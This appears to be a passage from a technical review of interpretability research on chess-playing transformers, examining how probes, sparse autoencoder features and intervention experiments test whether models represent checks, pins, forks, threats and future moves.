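The choice of token and layer matters too. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only at the full stop before White's move. The model might instead store a pin at the characters of the move that created it, such as `Bg4`, and fetch it through attention when needed. They also used only the sixth of eight layers, where the board is clearest. A property the model computes from a finished board could become clearer in the seventh. They therefore take low scores as a sign that Chess-GPT doesn't represent a property linearly, and leave open whether it represents the property at all.

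### A forced recapture and a quiet move

The game quoted earlier shows how these controls affect a claim about look-ahead. After four moves by each side, Black's queen on d4 faces White's on d1, and play continues `5.e3 Qxd1+ 6.Nxd1`.

Suppose a probe reads the model's activations just before Black's fifth move and correctly predicts that White's sixth move will land on d1. Black's fifth move is a queen capture on d1, after which White has exactly two legal moves, Nxd1 and Kxd1. Both land on d1, so the board and Black's move determine the answer. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the model represents moves two plies ahead. At most, it shows that the model predicts `Qxd1+`, which is the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

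Asking which piece recaptures is a slightly better question, since the king and the knight can both do so legally. But recapturing with the king gives up the right to castle, so a simple preference for keeping that right would predict the knight.

Exchanges on a single square can dominate a dataset. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected puzzles that were hard for a weak network and had a predictable reply. The reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. A rule that repeats the first move's square would predict the reply's square correctly 83% of the time. They trained their probe on the move after the reply, where this rule doesn't give the answer.

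A few turns later in the same game, Black's bishop has gone to g4 and taken White's bishop on e2, and a white knight has recaptured. Both sides have castled, Black queenside, and Black has moved a pawn to e5. The game continues `10.a3 Nf6 11.b4`.

White's tenth move, a3, captures nothing and attacks no piece, but it prepares to advance a pawn to b4. Black's knight on c6 and bishop on f8 both attack that square, and without the pawn on a3, White could not recapture there. After Black's reply, White has 20 legal moves and does not have to play b4.

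Suppose a probe reads the model's activations at the full stop before `a3` and predicts that White will play b4 on the move after a3. In many games White plays a3 and then something else, perhaps because a3 was only meant to keep Black's pieces off b4. To succeed across many games, the probe has to distinguish those where White follows a3 with b4 from those where White doesn't. If it does this better with the activations than it could with only the board and the move a3, the activations contain information about the continuation beyond the next move.

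This is better evidence, but other explanations are possible. The activations also reflect the players' skill and the course of the game, which the board doesn't show, and strong players may follow a3 with b4 more often. Adding the ratings and recent moves to B would test that. If a gain remained, the model might still expect both moves as parts of a familiar pattern, without choosing a3 because of b4. Only an intervention on the representation of b4 could show which is true.

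## Do the models represent checks, attacked squares, pins and forks?

Linear probes on Chess-GPT detect checks perfectly and attacked squares almost perfectly. For pins, forks and chances to capture the queen, they make about one mistake for every case they find. Most of this evidence comes from an appendix to Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of ways to train sparse autoencoders. They used the probes mainly as a benchmark for the autoencoders and discussed the individual probe scores only briefly.

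### The properties and their scores

For each property, Karvonen and colleagues wrote a program that looks at the board and answers yes or no. They chose the properties from their own knowledge of chess and from McGrath and colleagues' work on AlphaZero. The probes read the 8-layer model after layer 6, at the full stop before White's move, so White is always the player to move. These are the F1 scores:

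| Property | True when | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | White's king is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can give check | White has a move that would check Black's king | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Can capture the queen | White has a move that takes Black's queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Fork | White has a fork on Black's major pieces | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Pin | A piece cannot move without exposing its own king to capture | 0.67 | 0.00 |
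| Threatened squares (64 labels) | Black threatens the square | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Legal destinations (64 labels) | White can legally move to the square | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| En passant | White can make this special pawn capture, which is legal for one move only | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Ambiguous moves | Two white pieces of the same type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |

The game from the earlier sections illustrates some of these labels. At the full stop in `5.`, Black's queen on d4 faces White's queen on d1 with nothing between them. White can capture Black's queen, so the label for capturing the queen is yes, even though Black's knight on c6 would recapture and make the exchange even. After `5.e3 Qxd1+`, White is in check, can capture the queen, and has only one legal destination, d1.

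The pin label covers only pins against the king. Another game in the paper begins `1.e4 e6 2.Nf3 d6 3.Nc3 Ne7 4.d4 g6 5.Bg5`, which leaves Black's knight on e7 shielding the queen on d8 from White's bishop. Most players would call this a pin, but the position's pin label is "no".

The fork label applies only when White has a fork on the major pieces (normally the queen and rooks) and it is White's turn. Black has just moved, and players usually answer a fork by moving one of the attacked pieces away, so the label mostly covers forks that Black ignored, overlooked or walked into.

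### Interpreting the scores

An F1 score is easier to interpret as a ratio of mistakes to successes. Counting both missed cases and false alarms as mistakes,

mistakes per correct detection = 2 × (1/F1 − 1)

This gives 0.08 for threatened squares, 0.15 for checks that White can give, and about 1 for forks, pins and queen captures.

The probe's perfect score for check is weak evidence that the model represents threats, because the model may just be carrying forward the plus sign that marked the check a few characters earlier. An untrained network doesn't carry the sign forward in a form the probe can detect.

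A probe can get much of its score on threatened squares from an untrained model, because pieces tend to attack the same squares for long stretches of a game. At the start, Black's pawns attack every square of the sixth row, and a probe can guess that many of these attacks persist. Training the model still reduces the mistakes per correct detection from 0.44 to 0.08. But many attacked squares are empty, so the score mostly measures how well the probe detects where Black's pieces could capture, rather than what they could capture.

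The probe could also compute many of the attacks from the encoded board, since only attacks by bishops, rooks and queens depend on the squares in between. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the same probe on the true board, so it's unclear how much of the 0.96 comes from the encoded board alone.

The results for legal destinations and ambiguous moves show how much a probe can miss. More than 99% of Chess-GPT's moves are legal, so it must be able to work out where its pieces can go. Yet the probe for legal destinations makes about one mistake for every six squares it gets right. The model also has to recognise ambiguous moves, because PGN requires an extra letter for them, as in Rab8, but the probe for them scores only 0.72. This may be partly because, at the full stop, the model only has to predict the first character of White's move and can work out the rest as it writes. The model may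 therefore handle a property well a few characters later even if the probe for it scores only around 0.7.

Probes on Chess-GPT have an F1 score of 0.93 for available checks and 0.66 for available queen captures. This gap could appear even if the model represented both equally well, because F1 also falls when a property is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of all other positions. If the property holds in 35% of positions, the F1 score is 0.90. If it holds in 5%, the same probe scores 0.63, because the false alarms outnumber the real cases it finds. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how common each property is, but White can presumably give check much more often than it can take the queen.

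Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since en passant is also rare and its probe scores 0.96. But en passant is a much simpler property. It requires Black to have just advanced a pawn two squares to land beside a white pawn, and the two pawns can stand in only 14 arrangements. White's capture of a queen can involve any of 1,792 pairs of starting and target squares, and many of those captures also require the squares in between to be empty.

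The scores for forks and pins show that training gave the models information the probes can use, but comparison with the untrained scores of 0.01 and 0.00 exaggerates the gain. A probe with no useful information about a rare property does best by always answering no, which gives an F1 score of 0. Always answering yes would score 0.18 for a property found in one position in ten.

Karvonen and colleagues say more experiments are needed to determine whether Chess-GPT represents the six properties with scores below 0.95 at all. Similarly, in the blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen says that the model should represent the board state, but that it is less clear whether it represents "a fork is present".

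The model might represent each pinned piece separately without having a general signal for pins. The score of 0.67 is also evidence against each pinned piece having its own clear linear feature, because a probe could add these features up to detect any pin reliably. Such features might still exist at a different layer or character. It is unclear how much of the 0.67 a probe could get from the board alone. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* includes that comparison for a board-input network, but there is no such comparison for Chess-GPT's pin score.

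### Single features for threats

The autoencoders provide different evidence because they learn their features without labels for threats. One is the feature mentioned earlier for a rook's threat to a queen. Its exact scope is unclear, because Karvonen and colleagues name the queen as the target but add that the feature works regardless of the piece threatened. They also show a feature that covers only one kind of pin, where a piece blocks a check along a diagonal and becomes pinned. For example, if Black's bishop on b4 checks the king on e1 and White answers Nc3, the knight blocks the check and is now pinned.

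Both features have a precision above 0.95, meaning that when the feature is active, the property is present more than 95% of the time. If the rook feature is as general as described, it is good evidence that the model computes attacks, because no weighted sum of the squares' contents could detect all such threats without false alarms. The four-board argument in the previous section shows this if a queen replaces the king.

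A feature with high precision can still miss many threats, so Karvonen and colleagues scored the autoencoders in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the single best feature, which counts as a yes when its activity passes a threshold. For reconstruction, they took all the features with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, answered yes when any of them was active, and calculated the F1 score on another 1,000 games. The table gives the best scores among their autoencoders.

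| Property | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | Reconstruction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The best feature in the trained network detects available checks barely better than the best one in the untrained network. The untrained network's score of 0.52 probably comes from a feature that is active in nearly every position, whether or not a check is available. The gain from training is only slightly larger for pins, but much larger for forks and queen captures. Some features in the trained network therefore respond to forks and queen captures, though none detects them reliably.

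The reconstruction scores imply that the precise features miss most pins and forks. If their precision stays at 0.95 on the new games, the scores of 0.20 for pins and 0.13 for forks mean that they detect about 11% of pins and 7% of forks. The same calculation gives 46% for queen captures, whose reconstruction score of 0.62 is close to the linear probe's 0.66. The autoencoder may split queen captures into several narrower cases, such as captures by a rook, which would explain why a rule that accepts any of them does nearly as well as the linear probe's weighted sum.

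A low autoencoder score is weaker evidence than a low probe score that the model doesn't represent something. The autoencoders also recover the board less accurately than linear probes do, and Karvonen points out that an autoencoder might capture the model's representations faithfully and still have coverage well below 1.

### Checks and pins without a plus sign

A model trained on games that don't mark checks with a plus sign is a cleaner test of whether transformers represent checks. Schweich (2026), in *PAWN-Large*, trained a 10-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on about 50 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one token that gives only the starting square, the ending square and any promotion.

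Schweich's linear probe for whether the side to move is in check was 94.9% accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a king is in check in random games. If that happens in 5% of positions, a probe that always predicted "not in check" would be 95% accurate.

The model's moves are better evidence. Schweich tested it on several kinds of position, with 10,000 examples of each. Its moves were legal 99.6% of the time when the king was in check, 98.1% in double check (where two pieces attack the king at once and only a king move is legal), and 99.5% when a pin restricted a piece. A model that ignored pins would still often make a legal move by moving another piece. But if it chose at random among 25 apparently legal moves, and 5 of them were moves of the pinned piece ruled out by the pin, a fifth of its moves would be illegal.

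PAWN-Large must therefore compute checks and pins in some form. Computing them also helps Chess-GPT predict legal moves, because moving a pinned piece is usually illegal. No rule depends on forks, so representing them helps Chess-GPT only because human players make and exploit them, and would be almost useless for predicting random moves.

Other recent probing studies of transcript-trained models offer little evidence about threats. Davis and colleagues trained their probes only on the type and colour of the piece on each square, and Balogh and Jelasity also probed only for the board state.

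### Probes for puzzle themes

Gillin probed for tactics directly and got much weaker results. The positions came from Lichess puzzles, which are tagged with themes such as fork, pin or skewer (an attack on a valuable piece that exposes another piece behind it when it moves away). Gillin ran the moves of the game behind each puzzle through the model, stopping where the puzzle starts, and trained a linear probe for each theme at each layer.

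The probes did little better than 50%. Every theme's probe exceeded 50% at some layer, which Gillin takes as a sign that the model had learned a little. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would almost certainly exceed 50% at one or more of 12 layers. Average accuracy peaked later than layer 4, where most of Gillin's board probes peaked. This would be expected if the model computed tactics from the board, but the curves for individual themes were erratic.

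In the examples Gillin examined, the probes did well on obvious puzzles and detected some complicated tactics. But they missed other tactics completely, especially in longer puzzles, and sometimes detected themes that were absent.

Gillin partly blames the model's small size, but at 88 million parameters it is more than three times as large as the Chess-GPT model that Karvonen and colleagues probed. Having less training data is a more likely cause, since Chess-GPT learned from 400 times as many games. Gillin's model also seems to track the board less reliably. In one ordinary opening, White's king had moved from e1 to f1, but the probe still placed it on e1. In other positions, the probes misplaced many pieces at once. A model with such errors in its representation of the board would misjudge many threats, even if it had learned about tactics.

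The probing setup was harder too. Every position in Gillin's data came from a puzzle, so the probes had to tell one kind of tactic from another, rather than tactical positions from quiet ones. Gillin also used a single probe for both players' turns, while Karvonen and colleagues probed only before White's moves.

### A fork on the board and a fork in the solution

The two studies' fork probes would measure different things even on the same model. Suppose White has a knight on b5, and Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8 and nothing guarding c7. White moves the knight to c7, attacking both the king and the rook. Black has to move the king, and White takes the rook.

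As a puzzle, this position has the theme "fork", but Karvonen and colleagues' fork label would be "no" at every full stop in the transcript. Before White's move, the fork doesn't exist yet. By White's next turn, the king has moved and the knight attacks only the rook.

Karvonen and colleagues' label describes a static threat, which depends only on which pieces attack which on the current board. A puzzle theme describes a tactic that unfolds over several moves. If Black had a queen on d8 guarding c7, White might first have to lure it away, delaying the fork by at least a full turn. To predict the theme, a model has to find the winning line or recognise a kind of position that often leads to one. Chess-GPT could represent static threats well and still fail to predict puzzle themes, so Gillin's results would not contradict those of Karvonen and colleagues even if the two models were equally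 good.

The label for available checks falls between these two. It depends on what White's next move could achieve, but not on Black's reply or whether the check is a good idea. The probe's score of 0.93 therefore provides evidence about immediate possibilities but little about longer tactics.

Representing static threats also doesn't guarantee a network will act on them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, a board-input network that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating. Linear probes detected 172 properties of the current position, including attacked squares and tactical patterns, with an average accuracy of 96%, which hardly changed with the rating setting. Yet at settings below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of positions the researchers had selected because low settings lead to blunders there. Maia-2 is trained to imitate weak players'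 mistakes, so the low figure doesn't mean it lacks the information to do better.

Gillin suggests separating static threats from tactics further ahead by using only short puzzles or by training different probes for different look-ahead distances. On a model as strong as Chess-GPT, such probes could show whether a fork can be detected before it appears on the board, and how many moves before.

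## Does the model use what it represents about threats?

Chess-GPT has internal features for check that influence its next move, though they depend heavily on the plus sign in the transcript. Studies of transcript-trained models have produced no comparable evidence for pins, forks or attacks on pieces. Gillin planned to use the probes described earlier to intervene on tactics, but by January 2026 had finished only the training and probing. Recent work on board-input networks shows that such interventions can easily mislead.

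### Turning on the check features

The direct evidence comes from Kutasov and Steinberg's *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a five-day project at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. They warn that their code may contain bugs. They studied 30 of the 4,096 features in an autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on activations after layer 6 of the 8-layer Chess-GPT. These 30 had counted as perfect detectors of whether the player to move is in check. Many of them are active only during check, but stay inactive in many positions where the player is in check.

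For each feature, Kutasov and Steinberg collected the positions where it was most active and looked for what they had in common. Several features turned out to cover one kind of check:

| Feature | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| 3911 | from a knight |
| 3168 | from a rook or queen along the king's row |
| 614 | from a rook or queen above the king, along its column |
| 2794 | from a bishop or queen to the king's upper left |

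Almost all of the features had some exceptions, but the grouping suggests that they contain more than a copy of the text. In PGN, rook checks and queen checks are written with different letters, yet one feature covers both when they are along the same line. To distinguish a check along a row from one along a column, the model also needs information about the king's position.

To find out whether the model uses these features, Kutasov and Steinberg turned them on artificially:

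1. Run the model on a game and take the activation vector after layer 6.
2. Use the autoencoder to express the vector as feature activities, and record the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.
3. Set each of the 30 check features to 30% of its highest recorded activity.
4. Turn the features back into a vector, correct for the error recorded in step 2, and let the last two layers run on the result.
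5. Compare the model's score for the letter K, which starts a king move, with its score before the change.

Because of the correction in step 4, the whole procedure amounts to adding

x′ = x + Σ (0.3mᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the activity of check feature i, mᵢ is its maximum and dᵢ is its direction. It is the same kind of edit as adding the skill vector, but with 30 directions.

The score for K rose sharply, whether or not White was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg also report that turning the features down lowered the score. The last two layers therefore respond to these features in a way that fits check, since players in check move their king much more often.

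The edit also raised the scores of characters that can't come next. Kutasov and Steinberg think this is because many of the features belong to other places in the notation. When they sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, such as full stops and capture signs, almost half of the autoencoder's features were active almost entirely in one category. They therefore believe many of the 30 features don't affect the prediction at the full stop before White's move. They don't report turning on 30 unrelated features by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of the rise in K is specific to check.

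A higher score for K is also an imprecise measure. In human games, K often follows soon after a plus sign, so a model could learn to connect the two characters without representing which piece is attacking the king.

### Deleting the plus sign

Kutasov and Steinberg then tested the check separately from the plus sign that marks it. They first cut game records just before a plus sign, and Chess-GPT predicted the sign about 97% of the time. The check isn't yet marked at that point, so the model must compute it from the moves. The test included only moves that gave check, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly predicts a plus sign. But most moves are followed by a space, so training would heavily penalise a model that often made that mistake.

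Next, they deleted only the `+` from the record, turning `Nd4+ 26.` into `Nd4 26.`, and examined the model at the full stop. The 30 check features were almost never active. The probability the model assigned to legal moves fell from about 100% to about 60%.

At the full stop, these features respond to the geometry of the attack combined with a plus sign earlier in the transcript, and they barely activate without the sign. This confirms the suspicion in the previous section about the perfect scores for check. The linear probe for check may depend on the sign in the same way, but Kutasov and Steinberg tested only the autoencoder's features.

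The 60% is harder to interpret because some moves answer a check by luck. If a black knight lands on d4 where a white pawn can take it, White may well take it whether or not it gives check. Suppose a model that has missed the check still makes a legal move in a share b of positions, while a model that has noticed it always does. The share a of positions in which it noticed is then

a = (0.6 − b) / (1 − b)

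This gives one half if b is 0.2 and one third if b is 0.4. Kutasov and Steinberg expected that a model choosing at random among moves that ignore the check would score well below 60%, but they don't give a figure for b. If they are right, Chess-GPT has another way to get the information that doesn't use the 30 features.

This route could work in at least two ways. The model computed the check at the last character of `Nd4` in order to predict the plus sign, and attention could retrieve that result at later characters. Alternatively, the model may have no further signal for check but avoid moving its king to attacked squares, which linear probes can detect almost perfectly. The second mechanism would help only with king moves, so one could distinguish the two by comparing how often the model answers the unmarked check with a block or a capture to how often it plays the same moves when there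 is no check.

Chess-GPT may still compute check in the 40% of cases where it plays an illegal move. Every check in its training games is marked, so a missing plus sign is strong evidence that there is no check. Deleting the sign makes the text conflict with the model's own imperfect representation of the board, and relying on the text could be a reasonable way to predict the next move. Some of the errors may also occur because the altered text is unusual. A useful control would be to delete the plus sign from an earlier check that the player had already answered, which makes the text just as unusual but removes nothing the model needs for the next move.

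Models trained on UCI notation never face this conflict because none of their checks carry a mark. PAWN-Large, described in the previous section, made legal moves in 99.6% of the positions where its king was in check. Toshniwal and colleagues found a weaker ability in their model, which had seen only 200,000 games. They gave it the starting square of the piece that a human had moved next, and counted how often its predicted ending square left the king in check:

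| Piece to move when in check | Left in check: piece moved in the game | Left in check: another piece with a legal move |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| Any other piece | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |

The number of cases is small, and the starting square is a large hint because it identifies a piece that can answer the check. Even so, the model failed in about half of the cases where that piece was neither the king nor the one the human chose. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be imitating familiar replies to check instead of having learned a general rule.

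These results suggest that transformers can learn to compute checks from moves alone, and that Chess-GPT does so when it has to predict the plus sign. A few characters later, it relies mainly on the sign, which is easier to use and always correct in ordinary games.

### A placebo for pins

The rise in K shows that intervening on the check features changes the output. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows that this kind of evidence can prove little. The paper studies a 270-million-parameter chess transformer from DeepMind that plays without search. The network estimates the chance of winning after each possible move, sorts the estimate into one of many bins, and recommends the move with the best estimate. Because it takes the board as input, the results test the method but are not direct evidence about Chess-GPT.

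The researchers showed that a linear probe can detect pins in this network. They then took the difference between the network's average activations with and without a pin, and pushed the activations along that direction. This often moved the estimated chance of winning to a different bin, which looks like evidence that the network uses its representation of pins.

A test with a second, placebo direction made this much less convincing. The placebo direction represented a broader property, that a king is in line with a bishop, rook or queen. This is true of every pin, but also of many positions without one, such as when two pieces stand in between. Pushing equally hard along the placebo direction changed the output more than pushing along the pin direction did. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the placebo's effect didn't come from overlapping with the pin direction.

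A line-up between a queen and a king is arguably not a true placebo, because moving one piece may turn it into a check or a pin, so a good network should respond to it. The result therefore shows that we can't tell from a large effect on the output which property caused it. It doesn't show that the network ignores pins. A random direction would have been an easier control to beat, since it doesn't correspond to anything on the board.

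The network's recommended move also rarely changed. If it rates three moves at 52%, 49% and 30%, and the push lowers each by three points, all three ratings may fall into new bins, but the first move still has the highest rating. Similarly, Chess-GPT's score for K could rise a lot without making a king move the most likely.

In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, the layer where the probe detected pins best was not the layer where pushing had the greatest effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a possible reason. It finds that ordinary probes partly rely on directions that predict a concept well but have little influence on later layers. Restricting the probes to influential directions made them much better for steering while keeping most of their accuracy. So when pushing along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still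 use the property, and that direction may just be a poor one for steering.

### A fork detector that judged knight moves

A series of posts on Maia-3, another board-input network, shows a different way to misread an intervention. The author tried to find where the smallest version, with 5 million parameters, represents knight forks of the king and queen. The main tool was the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to activations from earlier in the network to show how strongly it favours each move at each depth.

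In *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, the score of the forking move first crossed a fixed threshold right after the attention step of block 5 (the sixth of eight) in about 92% of 500 forks. The second-best move crossed there only 18% of the time, so block 5 is not simply where the scores of good moves cross the threshold. When the author removed the enemy queen, so that the knight only gave check, about 70% still crossed at that point. When the author instead relocated the king, so that the knight only attacked the queen, 32% did. Through most of the network, the fork's score was close to the sum of separate contributions from the check and the attack on the queen, which gives little sign of a dedicated fork feature.

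In a causal test, the author removed the output of one attention head at a time. Removing head 5 of block 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, which would divide the fork's odds against each other move by about 19 if the other moves' scores stayed the same. The fork stopped being the top choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the block changed the fork's score by at most 0.14 and stopped the fork from being the top choice in at most 11 positions.

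This looked like a fork detector, and the comparison with other heads was a reasonable control, but all the positions involved a knight move. The author therefore removed the same head in positions with other kinds of moves. A negative number below means that the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means that the head normally suppresses it.

| Move | Average change in score without head 5 |
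|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that makes a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

The head hardly affects pawn forks, which are the same tactic with a different piece. Its effect on knight moves depends on whether the threat is real. It suppresses knight moves by an average of 0.56 when they attack the queen without creating a serious threat. The author now calls the head a "knight move auditor" that mainly suppresses pointless moves.

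The change of interpretation is well supported, but the emphasis on suppression is less so. The head's largest effect is still its support for knight forks, and it "mainly" suppresses moves only in the sense that most possible knight moves are quiet and bad. The author also chose the good and bad moves by the network's own ranking, and any head with a strong influence on knight moves would tend to support the moves the network ranks first and suppress those it ranks low. This selection can't explain why the head suppresses bad quiet moves about three times as strongly as bad attacking ones. That difference is better evidence that the head responds to threats.

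Removing head 5 showed that the network needs it to choose knight forks. It couldn't show that the head detects forks, because removing the part of a network that evaluates knight moves would also stop it from choosing knight forks. Testing pawn forks, which use the same tactic with a different piece, settled the question.

### What a convincing test would look like

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that a direction which reliably shifts a model's output provides a way to control that output. Claiming that the model represents a concept along that direction requires further evidence that the model itself uses the direction to compute its output.

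An intervention can even create an effect that never occurs in normal operation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case found by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose a layer stores two numbers. The first rises by 2 whenever there is a pin, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Now patch only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, using activations from a position with a pin:

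(2, 0) · (1, 1)/√2 = √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second number rises to 1 and the output changes, although a real pin would have left that number at 0. Patching the whole layer would add (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged. In a real language model, Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction reduced the difference between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole component changed it by only 8%. The effect of patching a single direction is suspect when it is much larger than the effect of patching the whole layer.

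Controls should also disturb the network as much as the real intervention does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering directions with three kinds of substitute: directions of the same length, directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt the output on unrelated inputs by the same amount. The real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale, and the substitutes shifted it by almost nothing. A placebo like the line-up direction is an even harder test, because it represents something that matters in chess. The choice of inputs matters too. Jenner and colleagues, who patched activations for future moves in Leela, note that if the two positions differ too much, many parts of the network will also differ and the result won't be specific.

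In chess, we can test whether changing a model's supposed representation of a threat changes its move in a way that fits the threat. Karvonen's piece deletions met this standard for the board. The closest result for threats is again from a network that takes the board as input, Maia-2. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in Maia-2 most closely associated with each concept, such as an attack on a particular square, and made them several times more active. They did this in positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players because it fails to deal with the threat or opportunity.

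| | No change | Random features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% |

For an attacked piece, a move counts as ignoring the concept if it neither moves the piece away nor defends it, so the change is specific and makes sense in chess. Random features produced much less of it, but they may be too weak a control. The procedure multiplies each feature's activity, and most features in a sparse autoencoder are at zero in any given position, so multiplying randomly chosen ones often changes nothing. Features for a different threat that is also on the board would be a better control.

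Jiao and colleagues made this kind of comparison in another experiment, where they left Maia-2's internal activations unchanged and retrained only its output layer, separately for each concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 82.8%. Output layers trained for other concepts did worse on average than the original at every level above the lowest, so the gain didn't come from better play in general. The gain shows that the activations contained enough information to answer the threat, but it doesn't show that the original output layer used that information.

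Chess-GPT's check features would allow an equally demanding test. Suppose White's king is on g1 and not in check, and f1, h1 and g2 are free. Turning on the feature for a rook or queen above the king should make the king leave its column, so after writing K the model should choose f or h over g. Turning on the knight-check feature just as strongly should also raise the score for K, but should not steer the model away from g2. Kutasov and Steinberg propose the first half of this experiment as future work. The deleted plus sign allows another test. After `Nd4 26.`, with the sign missing, turning on the knight-check feature should bring the share of legal moves back up from 60%, and turning on a rook-check feature should help less.

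## Does the model represent moves that have not been played?

Threats concern what a player could do on the next move. The internal tree search that Karvonen wondered about also involves what happens after that. At any point in a game, a model could represent the rest of the move it is writing, the opponent's reply, or the follow-up by the first player. In the game quoted earlier, which continues `10.a3 Nf6 11.b4`, they lie at these distances from the full stop in `10.`:

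| | In this game | Characters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Move being written | a3 | 1 to 2 |
| Opponent's reply | Nf6 | 4 to 6 |
| Follow-up | b4 | 11 to 12 |

To predict the next character well, a model needs information about the move being written. It doesn't need the reply or the follow-up.

### The move being written

A PGN model writes the first character of a move before the rest, and the right probability for that character is a sum over whole moves. After 1.e4, Gillin's model gives 25.4% to c5, 24.2% to e5, 17.5% to e6 and 9.0% to c6. A PGN model with the same expectations would need

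P(e) = P(e5) + P(e6) ≈ 0.42 and P(c) = P(c5) + P(c6) ≈ 0.34

so its likeliest first character would be e, although c5 is the likeliest move. In a common opening, a model could learn these totals by heart. In a position it has never seen, it has to work out roughly which moves are plausible before it writes anything.

At the full stop before `a3`, by contrast, the training penalty depends only on the probability the model assigns to the character `a`. Working out Nf6 three characters later, when Black is to move, doesn't increase that penalty. Representing the reply earlier might help, since people choose moves partly for what comes afterwards. But a model could also learn that people play `a3` in such positions without representing why.

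Davis and Sukthankar studied how the prediction for the current move develops across the layers of Toshniwal's UCI model. They ran 1,000 Lichess games through the model, cutting each after 20 tokens, or five moves by each player. They then used the logit lens, as in the Maia-3 work, to get a score for each of the 77 tokens in the vocabulary after each of the 12 layers. In one example, the game record ends with c1, the starting square of a bishop. The model's final prediction is that the bishop moves to e3, and the scores already favour e3 after layer 2.

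Over all the games, the scores from the input vector, before any layer has processed it, have a cosine similarity near zero with the final scores. By layer 9, the median similarity is 0.92. However, cosine similarity can be high even when two layers disagree about the best move. For example, if both give 75 of the tokens a score of −10, but one gives the remaining two tokens 5 and 3 while the other gives them 3 and 5, the similarity is above 0.999. The layer-9 and final scores are also similar partly because the final vector is the layer-9 vector plus whatever the last three layers add.

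Davis and Sukthankar therefore also compared rankings. One measure checks whether a layer's top choices match the final ones. Another gives partial credit by dividing the final probability of the layer's top choices by the final probability of the model's top choices. With the probabilities above, a layer that ranked e5 first when the final choice was c5 would score 0 on the first measure and 24.2/25.4 ≈ 0.95 on the second. Early layers often gave a high rank to tokens that the last layer also gave a high probability, but the final top choice typically emerged only in the last three layers.

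This is reasonable evidence that the model has several candidate moves in its early layers and chooses between them in later ones. But the games stop after five moves each, which weakens the evidence, because a layer that had only learned which squares are popular in openings would also do well. Davis and Sukthankar don't compare their results with such a baseline. They also suggest that the last five layers "likely play a role in long-term strategy", but their method can't test this because it translates activations only into scores for the next token.

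### The reply and the follow-up

Nobody appears to have published a probe that tests whether a transcript-trained chess model represents the opponent's reply or the player's own follow-up. Existing probes target the board, the players' skill, and threats or other immediate possibilities. Gillin came closest, hoping to find the feature for a tactic before the tactic appears on the board, but has not tested for this separately.

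There is still reason to expect the model to represent moves that have not been played. Training adds up the penalties for all the characters in a game, and attention lets the model use activations from earlier characters when it predicts later ones. The penalty for the N in Nf6 therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the full stop before a3. When training reduces that penalty, it can also change the earlier computation.

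Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two ways information about later tokens could end up in earlier activations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). In pre-caching, the model computes something at the present token because it will be useful later, even if it is useless for the present prediction. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be useful later as well.

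Wu and colleagues used myopic training to separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs. The model can still use earlier activations when it processes later tokens, but errors on those later tokens no longer change how it computes the earlier activations. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching matters for the task.

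The first experiment uses a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. It must output x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, but it can compute one at each step and add up the stored values when it needs them. The ordinary model learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so each stored value had a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of never being used. Its error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

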